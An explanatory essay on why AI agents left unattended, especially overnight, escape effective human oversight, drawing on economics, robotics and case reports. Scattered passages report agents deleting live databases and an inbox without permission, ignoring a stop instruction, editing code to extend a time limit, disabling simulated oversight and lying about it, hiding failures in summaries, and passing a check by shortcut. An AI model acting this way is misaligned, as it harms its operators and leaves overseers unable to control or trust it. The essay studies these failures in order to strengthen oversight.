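# AI autonomy and weak oversight: why they go together and what can separate them

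## What it means to leave an AI agent unattended

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can take the action itself. Companies sell agents largely as a way to get work done without attending to it, and by 2026 some products ran around the clock. The usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is human oversight, which requires the attention that buyers hope to save.

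In a hypothetical case, a firm instructs an agent at 21:00 to move its customer database to new software. Few customers use the service at night, so the firm can take parts of it offline. The work lasts ten hours and takes 1,000 actions, one every 36 seconds on average. Most are easy to undo or repeat, such as reading a table, copying it, and comparing the copy with the original. Ten are irreversible, meaning that nobody can fully undo their effects. For example, the agent emails customers about a new login page and deletes the old database once the copy looks complete. The engineer responsible goes home at 21:00 and returns at 07:00, when the agent finishes.

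Ten irreversible actions in a thousand is a realistic share. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of the company's models, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. Claude could examine only one call at a time, so the count would miss a series of steps that look harmless but have a permanent result.

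A run is one stretch of work by an agent, from the instruction until the agent stops. A run is unattended if no person is watching or ready to respond at once. An on-call engineer whose phone would wake them would make the migration a borderline case, but in the example nobody is on call.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person approving or directing each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design choice that developers can make separately from what the agent is able to do. They grade it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level, observer. The firm could have started the same agent at 14:00 and made it wait for the engineer's consent before every change. The agent is no more capable at 21:00, but it now has permission to continue alone. Feng and colleagues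 also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which shrinks when an agent has few tools. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little harm. The migration agent has both access to a live database and permission to act alone, and the firm could reduce its risk by restricting either.

Oversight is the ability of a person or institution to see what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also defines oversight in terms of monitoring and intervening, and adds that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise trouble and the power to act on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) requires a human overseer to be "systematically prepared" and in a position to monitor and step in. At 02:00 the firm's engineer meets half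 of that standard, knowing the database better than anyone but being asleep.

### Approval, monitoring and review

A person can oversee an agent's run by approving actions before they happen, monitoring the agent while it works, or reviewing the run afterwards. Baum and Laux compare approval to a gate, where nothing happens until a person opens it, and monitoring to a switch, where the work continues unless a person throws it. They would not call the gatekeeper an overseer, because someone who must click "approve" for the work to proceed is a component of the process. In ordinary usage, which is looser, a person who reads each request and sometimes refuses is clearly overseeing something.

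Requiring approval remains an effective check overnight, but the firm loses the night's work. If the agent needs consent for all 1,000 actions and the engineer spends 30 seconds on each, approving them takes more than eight hours, nearly as long as the run. If it needs consent only for the ten irreversible actions and the first comes up at 23:00, the agent sits idle until 07:00. The firm could instead let the agent announce each deletion and proceed after ten minutes unless someone objects. Baum and Laux point out that this changes the person's role in kind, because the agent no longer needs consent and the person must intervene to stop it. The change looks small by day, when someone is there to object, but at night nobody objects and the agent deletes the database after ten minutes.

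Monitoring needs someone awake and paying attention, so it ends when the engineer leaves. The firm could hire a night shift, which would take ten hours of a skilled person's time. Even then, the watcher may react too slowly to prevent damage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and the attached backups one afternoon to a single command from an agent.

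Review afterwards is the only form of oversight that works overnight without interrupting the run. At 07:00 the engineer can open the log and reconstruct what the agent did, but an email sent in error at 22:00 will have been in customers' inboxes for nine hours. Reading the log also takes work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents with the names of two cities. A log of 1,000 database actions would be far longer, and the engineer will probably settle for a summary. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that a summary can hide the point where the decisive action occurred.

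A person can review an action hours after the agent prepares it and still be in time. Baum and Laux's criterion is whether a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. If the agent prepared its ten irreversible actions and left them for the morning, the engineer could still refuse any of them at 07:00. The agent would have to order its work so that nothing else depended on those actions.

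People can also set limits before a run starts, and these limits apply even when nobody is present. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for the driver to correct, though someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They suggest that this kind of advance control may still work for agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for people to control by reacting.

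The nearest real counterpart to the overnight migration had no such limits. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website. The developer had connected a Claude Opus 5 agent directly to the site's live database and allowed it to run commands. The agent used the tool Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma needs a scratch database for this, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the live one, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. Most of the data was recoverable from backups and other copies, and the agent itself reported the damage within minutes. Antipov blames the access as much as the error, because the developer had set up no separate test database, restricted account or confirmation step. An account without the right to delete tables would have stopped the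 command whether or not anyone was watching.

### One claim, three readings

Some people claim that an agent's autonomy is worth most where human oversight is weakest. They can mean quite different things by this, and evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

They may mean that saved supervision is part of what makes autonomy valuable. If the engineer has to watch the agent for all ten hours, the firm may get faster work but doesn't free up the engineer's night. Shi and DiFranzo write that the reduction in step-by-step supervision "is part of the product", the starting point of what they call the reduced-supervision paradox. Passi and Singh agree that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action. Enthusiasts praise the same benefit. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis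 on an agent that had done "eight hours of work while you slept". On this reading, the claim is nearly a matter of arithmetic, since every hour of watching reduces the hours saved. But it covers only oversight that takes human time. An automatic check can halt the migration when two totals disagree while the engineer sleeps. An agent may also be valuable under constant watch because it does the job better or more cheaply than a person.

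Another possible explanation is that the same conditions, namely the length of the work, the hour, the distance and the speed, make autonomy more valuable and also make the agent harder to watch. The firm migrates at night because its customers are asleep, but so is its engineer. A longer run saves more labour but has more steps to check, and Anthropic notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Distance can matter even within one home. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask before acting on an email inbox. In Goldman's account, the agent lost that instruction and began deleting the inbox, and Yue had to run to the computer to deal with it. The same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

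If autonomy and weak oversight occur together because they share the same conditions, then autonomy does not itself weaken oversight, and a firm can sometimes change those conditions. For example, a colleague twelve time zones away could monitor the migration during the day, from 09:00 to 19:00 local time. Monitoring would still take that colleague's time, so the firm would still save labor by leaving the agent unattended. A deletion that takes nine seconds would also be too fast for a person in any time zone to stop.

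The remaining explanation is that people handed over the easily checked tasks first, so the gains still to be had are in tasks that are hard to check. Code suits early automation because programmers can run tests on it. The migration is only partly easy to check. A simple count can confirm that every customer record arrived, but no count can show that the agent merged two people with the same name. Passi and Singh found a similar case in a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its own routine work. The agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's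 procedure.

The evidence for this order of events is suggestive at best. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But a sample of single calls over-represents work that takes many of them, as programming does. Software engineers were also the first to build and use these tools at scale, which could explain their lead whether or not code is easy to check. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier model on verifiable tasks, yet thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. One would expect this unevenness if checkable work comes first, but it doesn't show where the most valuable remaining work lies. Better methods of checking could also make some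 hard-to-check tasks easy to check.

### Why unattended runs bear on catastrophic risk

An unattended agent that botches a customer database can disrupt a firm for a week, but the stakes are higher when the agent operates a power grid or helps to build the next AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents' failures can do greater harm than those of other AI systems because people have fewer chances to intervene.

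Ordinary errors are enough to cause trouble. Suppose each of the 1,000 actions has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The chance of an error in one of the ten irreversible actions is only about 1%, but an earlier error can make a correctly executed irreversible action harmful. If the agent makes a faulty copy at 23:00 and deletes the original at 04:00, the deletion works as intended but the data is lost. During the day, the engineer would have had five hours to notice the bad copy.

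An agent that pursues the wrong goal is worse, because it may work against the people who would stop it. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. Loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. Whoever deploys the agent has most say over the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues assess it by how critical the surrounding systems are and by the agent's access and permissions. The assessment should also include whether anyone is on duty, because the same permissions offer more opportunity when nobody will look for ten hours.

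Milder forms of the problem have already appeared in testing. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that tried to edit the code to extend its time limit when experiments ran over. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues summarise, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Such behaviour would undermine even the review at 07:00, which is useful only if the agent could not alter the log.

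## Why operators gain by withdrawing supervision

Robotics researchers have long had a way to measure what a person gains by looking away from a machine. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a quantity called fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once. It depends on two lengths of time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person needs to check the robot and set it going again. (Olsen and Goodrich write "interaction effort", because much of the work is thinking, but in most cases it comes down to time.)

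Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

The same calculation applies to AI agents. If each check takes five minutes and an agent can then work alone for 25, one person can run six agents by checking them in turn. If the agents can work alone for eight hours, one person can run 97. Operators, the firms or people that deploy agents and decide how closely to supervise them, therefore have a strong reason to check less often.

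Cutting each check to two and a half minutes also lets the person supervise 11 agents instead of six, without leaving any agent unwatched for longer. But to reach 97 agents this way, the person would have to finish each check in about 16 seconds.

Few people could run 97 agents in practice. Olsen and Goodrich point out that there may not be enough work for that many robots. They add that interaction time rises with the number of robots, because a person has to remember what each one was doing. If catching up with an agent after eight hours takes 20 minutes rather than five, fan-out drops from 97 to 25. Olsen and Wood later used the equation in reverse in *Fan-out*. They measured how many robots people kept active and calculated the interaction effort from that.

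The formula also leaves out harm. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. If it is neglected, the only loss is some progress. The migration agent with the faulty copy doesn't stop, and by the usual measures it is still working well when it deletes the original. Olsen and Goodrich saw a mild version of this, in which a robot could be moving fast towards its target while heading into a dead end. Users often stepped in before the robot detected a problem.

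Withdrawing supervision also lets an agent work while the engineer is away, which for someone with a 40-hour week is the other 128 hours, or 76% of the week. In a ten-hour night, an agent that needs a check every 25 minutes stops after the first 25, while one that can run unchecked until morning works all ten hours. A firm that owns its robots or computers wastes equipment when they sit idle overnight. A firm that rents an agent and pays by use wastes nothing by leaving it idle, but its work finishes later.

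### How much review is worth paying for

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, set the savings from neglect against the damage. They write the expected cost of each action an agent takes as

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of the agent's actions that nobody reviews, from 0 to 1, and c_r is the cost of reviewing one action. The expected harm from one unreviewed action is h, the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it would do. The parameter β sets how fast harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, because uncaught errors feed into later actions that nobody reviews. The first half of the formula is the cost of review, and the second half is the expected harm.

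Leaving slightly more of the work unreviewed saves c_r and adds h(1 + 2βa) in damage. The operator's costs are lowest where these are equal, which gives

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

This holds only when the harm from one action, h, is in a middle range. If h exceeds the cost of reviewing the action, c_r, the operator should review everything. If h is below c_r/(1 + 2β), the operator should review nothing. Without propagation (β = 0), the middle range disappears and the operator should review either everything or nothing.

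Darapaneni and colleagues use β = 1.5. With the cost of a review set at 1, a harm of 0.3 gives a* = 0.78, so the operator should review about a fifth of the actions. A harm of 0.8 gives a* = 0.08, so the operator should review nearly all of them. The book describes the first agent's harm as "a third" of the review cost, but an exact third would give a* = 0.67, so a small error in estimating harm can substantially change how many actions the operator should review.

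One agent's mistakes do much more harm than the other's. For the low-harm agent, the loss per action is 0.73 under the best policy and 0.75 with no review at all, so an operator who stops checking is barely worse off. For the other agent, the loss is 0.99 under the best policy and 2 with no review.

Darapaneni and colleagues do not consider the time of day, but their formula can be extended to cover it, here with invented numbers. Suppose that review costs three times as much at night, because the firm has to pay an engineer to stay awake and the one on shift may not know this database. For the agent with a harm of 0.8, the best unreviewed share then rises from 0.08 to 0.92 because review is more expensive, even though the agent is no safer than it was in the afternoon.

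Errors also run longer at night before anyone finds them. If this doubles the harm, the best share falls back to 0.29. But if customers or other firms bear half of that doubled harm, the operator's best choice returns to 0.92.

| Case (β = 1.5) | Review cost, c_r | Harm the operator counts, h | Best unreviewed share, a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low harm, day | 1 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Higher harm, day | 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
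| Higher harm, night, review cost tripled | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| The same, harm doubled | 3 | 1.6 | 0.29 |
| The same, operator bears half the harm | 3 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

For a given β, the best share depends only on the ratio of review cost to harm. The operator therefore gains from more autonomy at night only if night raises the cost of review by a larger factor than it raises the harm that the operator counts. In the last row of the table, the operator saves about 0.47 per action by choosing a share of 0.92 instead of 0.29, and the extra harm to other people is about 1.41.

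Nobody has measured any of these quantities in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that review prevents all the harm from an action. If reviewers caught only half of it, the best share in the second daytime case would rise from 0.08 to 0.25, so the case for paying reviewers is weaker when they miss more harm. The formula also averages over very different actions, and it makes little sense to use one figure for both the migration's ten irreversible steps and all its routine ones. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend a separate level of autonomy for each type of action. Leaving the riskiest steps until morning would also avoid the night rate.

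There is some evidence that c_r and h affect how much people check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research on overreliance, where a person accepts an incorrect AI output. Participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort (roughly, a lower c_r) or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them (roughly, h). The book adds that a firm's capacity to review does not grow just because its agents can produce more code.

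The person who decides how carefully to check an AI system's work may also have different incentives from the firm. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models an employee who can hand a task to an AI system and then choose how hard to look for errors. Checking takes effort, and an employee who finds an error has to redo the task, but much of the benefit of careful checking goes to the institution.

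### When checking costs more than the firm will pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) They give each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

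c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

where w is the wage of an expert who can judge the work, S_nm is that expert's experience, and t_fb is the feedback latency, the time until the true outcome of the work shows itself. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports an error in milliseconds. A venture capital investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as part of the cost because someone remains answerable for the outcome until it is known. In the migration, a wrongly merged pair of customers might go unnoticed for weeks, until one of them complained.

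Experience makes checking faster, since a good expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but experts also charge more. If pay rises faster with experience than speed does, the hardest work becomes more expensive to check as the checkers improve.

A firm will automate a task if an agent costs less than a person. It will verify the result if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones:

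| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Copying tables and counting records belong in the Safe Industrial Zone, but deciding which of two million customer records refer to the same person may well belong in the Runaway Risk Zone.

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will often do better by sending agents into that zone unchecked. Suppose a task costs 100 if a person does it and 5 if an agent does it, and properly checking the agent costs another 150. An unchecked agent causes expected harm of 120, of which the firm bears 40. The firm's expected cost is then 100 with a person, 155 with a checked agent and 45 with an unchecked one, so it chooses the unchecked agent. But the total cost of that choice, including the harm that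 falls on others, is 125, which is more than the cost of using a person.

Competition can make this worse. Buyers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work, so unchecked work, which is cheaper, drives out checked work, which is better. A firm that invests in checking also produces tools and precedents that its rivals can use for free.

In the model, firms also have a reason to increase supervision. A firm with more agents has more to lose from unchecked errors, so its optimal verification budget rises with the number of agents, as long as it bears some of the loss. If it bears none, the budget falls to the minimum. Whether firms withdraw supervision therefore depends heavily on who pays for failures, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how much of the loss firms bear today.

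### Does checking have to stay expensive?

Catalini and colleagues predict a widening gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. This prediction depends on the cost of checking work falling more slowly than the cost of doing it. They expect this because human time is limited and experience takes years to build. They also expect automation to remove the junior jobs in which people gain that experience.

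Their equation makes the conclusion somewhat too easy to reach. It multiplies an expert's wage by the entire wait for an outcome, so any task with slow feedback becomes unaffordable almost by construction. In practice, an expert who approves a project in January does other work until the results arrive in December. During the wait, the firm bears a risk that depends on how much could go wrong, which the equation leaves out. The equation therefore gives a high verification cost for an agent's choice of office carpet if the result takes ten years to learn, even though a bad choice would do little harm.

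Catalini and colleagues also describe plenty of work that is easy to check. People can use an AI system's mathematical proof without understanding how the system found it, as long as they can check the proof. Better tools for observing agents would shorten the feedback latency in other fields. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which treats verification cost as a limit on how firms assemble work from separate agents, distinguishes outputs that are hard to verify only because nobody has invested in the tools. For those outputs, the limit should loosen as evaluation technology improves.

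The layout of the work also affects how much effort it takes to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a small improvement in how a scientific paper structures its argument saves effort for every reader who wants to verify it, because each of them has to reconstruct the reasoning. An agent can save its engineer effort in the same way. If the migration agent lists every pair of customers it merged and its reason for each, the engineer can start with the doubtful pairs at 07:00 instead of searching 1,000 logged actions for them. The list is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it, so the engineer would still have to compare a sample with the original records.

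According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), human effort stays roughly constant for routine work that a program can check, however large the task. For new work, effort grows in proportion to the size of the task even if checking is perfect, because someone still has to decide what a correct result would be. For example, no test can settle whether a married couple who share an email address should count as one customer or two, so the firm has to decide.

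The assumption that verification takes a lot of effort is therefore most plausible where the task is new, the outcome takes a long time to appear and the possible loss is large. Much of the migration is not like that, and an operator who leaves all of it unchecked because one part is hard to check gives up protection that would take little effort.

### Using AI to check AI

Operators may try to reduce the cost of review by giving the job to another AI system. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, because an agent and a checker with similar designs and training data will share blind spots, so the checker will tend to accept the agent's most plausible mistakes. In their model, AI checking makes systems drift away from human intentions much faster than human checking would, but they assume the size of this difference rather than deriving it from data.

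*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, which found that they share many errors. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that the problem won't go away as models improve.

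In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models forecast 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Buying the checker from another company may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

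AI judges may make the same errors for reasons other than shared training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge with human raters and found that both kinds erred in the same places. Some of these shared errors could reflect disagreement among the raters, or conventions that nobody had written down for the judges, but the data were not enough to distinguish these causes.

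A second AI checking the first is no worse than no check, even if their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose the agent makes ten errors in a night and the firm expects its AI checker to miss one of them. If the two share blind spots, the checker might miss six, which is still better than missing all ten. The danger is that the firm believes only one got through. If it then stops its morning review, or runs ten such agents because one seemed safe, it will suffer more damage than before. Catalini and colleagues are right about false confidence, but how much harm it does depends on how operators act on it.

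Their objection also doesn't apply to checks that contain no AI. A program that counts records before and after a copy shares no training data with the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly insist that when several agents pass work along a chain, at least one should verify against an independent source. In their illustration, each handover loses 3% of what the user originally meant, so five agents lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. An operator who puts agents in charge of other agents to escape the limits on fan-out will have to deal with this loss too.

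### How employers have managed work they could not see

Employers delegated work they couldn't watch long before AI. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) argued that uncertainty often leads employers to rely more on performance pay. Economists had expected it to make them rely less, since employees dislike having their income depend on luck. Prendergast describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. Headquarters knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions there, watches what the manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profits.

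The studies that Prendergast collected mostly fit this account. In all three that he lists on farmers who paid their rent with part of the harvest, the farmers kept a larger share where returns were riskier. In riskier markets, companies were more likely to hand shops to franchisees, whose income depends on sales. But among the studies of executives, three found the relationship he predicted, three found the reverse and five found no relationship.

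A firm that leaves an agent alone overnight and judges it by the result is treating it like the manager in Armenia, except that it can't pay the agent a share of the profits. Darapaneni and colleagues note that an artificial agent has no interests of its own that such pay could align with the firm's. Its work can still go wrong because the firm described the goal incompletely, the agent relied on information the firm never saw, or the firm sees the outcome but not the steps. The firm could instead tie the vendor's pay to results. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell guaranteed outcomes and compete on how much risk they can carry.

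Prendergast's argument depends on headquarters being able to measure results reliably. If accounts are easier to falsify in Armenia than in Canada, tying pay to profit becomes less attractive in Armenia, where headquarters knows least, and his result can reverse. Similarly, judging AI agents by their results is a reasonable substitute for watching them if the results are easy to measure, but it fails in the Runaway Risk Zone.

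American trucking shows what can happen when monitoring becomes easier. A carrier once knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. Drivers could wear out the truck by speeding, then take a long break and still deliver on time. They had more chances to do this on long journeys. One solution was for drivers to own their trucks and pay for the wear themselves. But an owner could refuse a return load that a company driver would have to take.

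In the late 1980s trucking companies began to install on-board computers. The simplest were trip recorders, which cost about $500 in 1992 and stored a truck's speed, braking and fuel use for the company to read when the truck returned. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, used US census surveys of trucks from 1987 and 1992 to compare changes in who owned the trucks. Drivers had been more likely to own their trucks on long journeys, where monitoring was hardest. Driver ownership fell where companies adopted the computers, and it fell most on those long journeys. Trucks with computers also used less fuel, and the difference was greater for company drivers than for drivers who owned their trucks and already had a reason to save fuel. Companies chose which trucks to equip, so the comparison is less conclusive than an experiment, but the fuel data support the view that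 monitoring changed how people drove.

Distance and weak oversight went together for carriers until an inexpensive device, the trip recorder, separated them. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to separate autonomy from weak oversight in AI agents, but the comparison is imperfect. Most trip recorders only let carriers review a trip afterwards, and an agent can destroy a database before anyone reads its record. Later review worked for trucks because they wear out gradually and because drivers were more careful when they knew the carrier would read the record.

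Better information can lead some firms to do work themselves and others to contract it out. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* examined how the spread of on-board computers from 1987 to 1997 affected whether companies with goods to ship used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Features that improved drivers' incentives led shippers to use their own trucks more, while features that helped dispatchers assign trucks efficiently led them to hire carriers. Better records of what agents do could likewise lead some firms to run agents themselves and others to hire a specialist that supervises agents for many clients.

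### Liability and insurance

In the night-time example, the operator left 92% of actions unreviewed when it bore half the harm, and 29% when it bore all of it. Liability law is the traditional way to close that gap. If the operator must compensate everyone its agent harms, its costs equal society's, and it has a reason to pay for checking or to keep the agent off the task without being told how many actions to review.

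Fines can have a similar effect. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whose main provisions take effect in 2026 and 2027, sets a maximum penalty of 2.5 billion rupees for failing to safeguard personal data. Darapaneni and colleagues work through an example in which good safeguards cost a firm 100 million rupees a year, and a breach would cost it the maximum fine plus a billion rupees in reputational damage. If there is a 15% chance that a breach happens and the regulator catches and punishes it, weak safeguards have an expected cost of 525 million rupees, so the firm should comply. Complying is cheaper as long as that chance is above about 3%. They argue that when fines are this large, the regulator's ability to detect failures matters more than the size of the fine.

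Insurance spreads losses that would otherwise ruin a firm, but it can also weaken the firm's reason to supervise its agents. If the premium doesn't depend on how the firm runs them, the insurer bears the harm and the firm does best by reviewing nothing. The incentive returns if the insurer charges more for unreviewed actions or refuses to cover them. To do that, the insurer has to know how often agents fail and what this client's agents did. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit. They predict from their model that strict liability and compulsory insurance will create demand for checking, but they offer no market data to support this.

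Some losses are too large for the operator to pay. A firm with $10 million in assets that causes $100 million in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, whatever a court decides, and has little financial reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance raises the amount available, but only up to the policy's limit. A firm that bears less of the loss also has reason to spend less on prevention. Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a result that Gordon and Loeb derived for information security in 2002, which holds that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For a firm that counts only a tenth of the loss, that ceiling falls to about 3.7% of the full expected loss.

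Other losses are too hard to trace. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that misreads a page on a supplier's website and places forty bad orders before anyone looks. The supplier wrote the page, a search tool retrieved it, the AI model acted on it, and the firm gave the agent authority to buy and then failed to check. A court can divide the blame only if a record connects the page to the orders. When no one watches a run, the log may be the only evidence, and the firm that would have to pay usually controls it. Liability could encourage firms to keep poor records, unless courts hold missing records against them.

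The hardest case is a risk to which every firm contributes a little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which agents divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. As the total diverted rises, so does the probability of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Each firm takes this probability as given, because its own agents barely change it. Nobody can sue over the loss, because no particular firm has caused it.

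In Pinter's model, more verification alone also does not necessarily leave people better off. When all firms verify more, more AI capacity goes into useful work, so firms compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages make the useful work less profitable, which partly offsets the reduction in diversion. To gauge the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values, which gives only weak evidence. Their central answers implied fairly little diversion, although the adverse scenarios produced much larger losses. The theoretical result is more useful. In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, even though no single firm has enough reason to make the shift alone.

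## Why human oversight weakens on long, late, distant and fast work

An operator may be willing to pay for supervision and still get little of it, because people find it harder to oversee work that is long, late, distant or fast. Work that takes expert knowledge is also hard to oversee, even if it is short and done during the day.

On a long run, the overseer doesn't see most of the steps. An engineer who has time to read 50 of the migration's 1,000 actions, picked at random, has a 5% chance of seeing any particular one. A summary, which the agent itself may have written, can leave out the decisive step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Even a complete record may not help much. Passi and Singh note that the relevant details are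 scattered across plans, tool calls and the agent's memory, so a reader often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

Overseers take longer to respond at night and on weekends. Someone has to notice the problem and reach a person who can deal with it, and that person then has to work out what is going on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An engineer woken by a phone call at 02:00 has no such preparation. If the engineer spends 15 to 30 minutes catching up, the migration agent takes another 25 to 50 actions in the meantime. The engineer could stop the agent before investigating, but only if it is safe to leave the database half moved. Fewer colleagues are around to help, and whoever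 is awake may not have the authority to revoke the agent's access.

At a distance, the overseer loses detail and sometimes control. An engineer who follows the migration on a phone sees notifications instead of the database, and can do nothing while the phone has no signal. A two-second delay on the line hardly matters with an agent that acts every 36 seconds, though it could matter a great deal to someone assisting a driverless car remotely. If the connection fails altogether, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that proceeds unless someone objects carries on. Even a working connection may not be enough. The agent that deleted messages from Summer Yue's inbox did not stop when told to, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

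When a system acts quickly, the overseer can't judge an action before it takes effect. Bainbridge argued that a computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person, and take more into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the process.

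Running many agents at once creates the same difficulty. An engineer overseeing 25 agents like the one in the migration would face a new action every 1.4 seconds. The firm could slow the agents to a pace a person can follow, but it would save less time.

When work requires expertise, an overseer may see all of it and still not know whether it is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke a requirement but passed the checks provided. People who rated themselves beginners found and fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable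 effect, which suggests that knowing the subject matters more than knowing the tool.

Experts can also lose the knowledge they need. Bainbridge warned that people who only watch a process get out of practice at running it, and then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Automated plants at the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents now have this effect on the people who oversee them. Much of the research they cite concerns other kinds of automation or AI use, so it supports the worry but doesn't show how quickly engineers get worse at reviewing an agent's work.

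### Watching without noticing

Hiring a night shift would put someone in front of the screen, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the first major laboratory studies of this, reported in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people's ability to detect occasional signals had clearly declined after about half an hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

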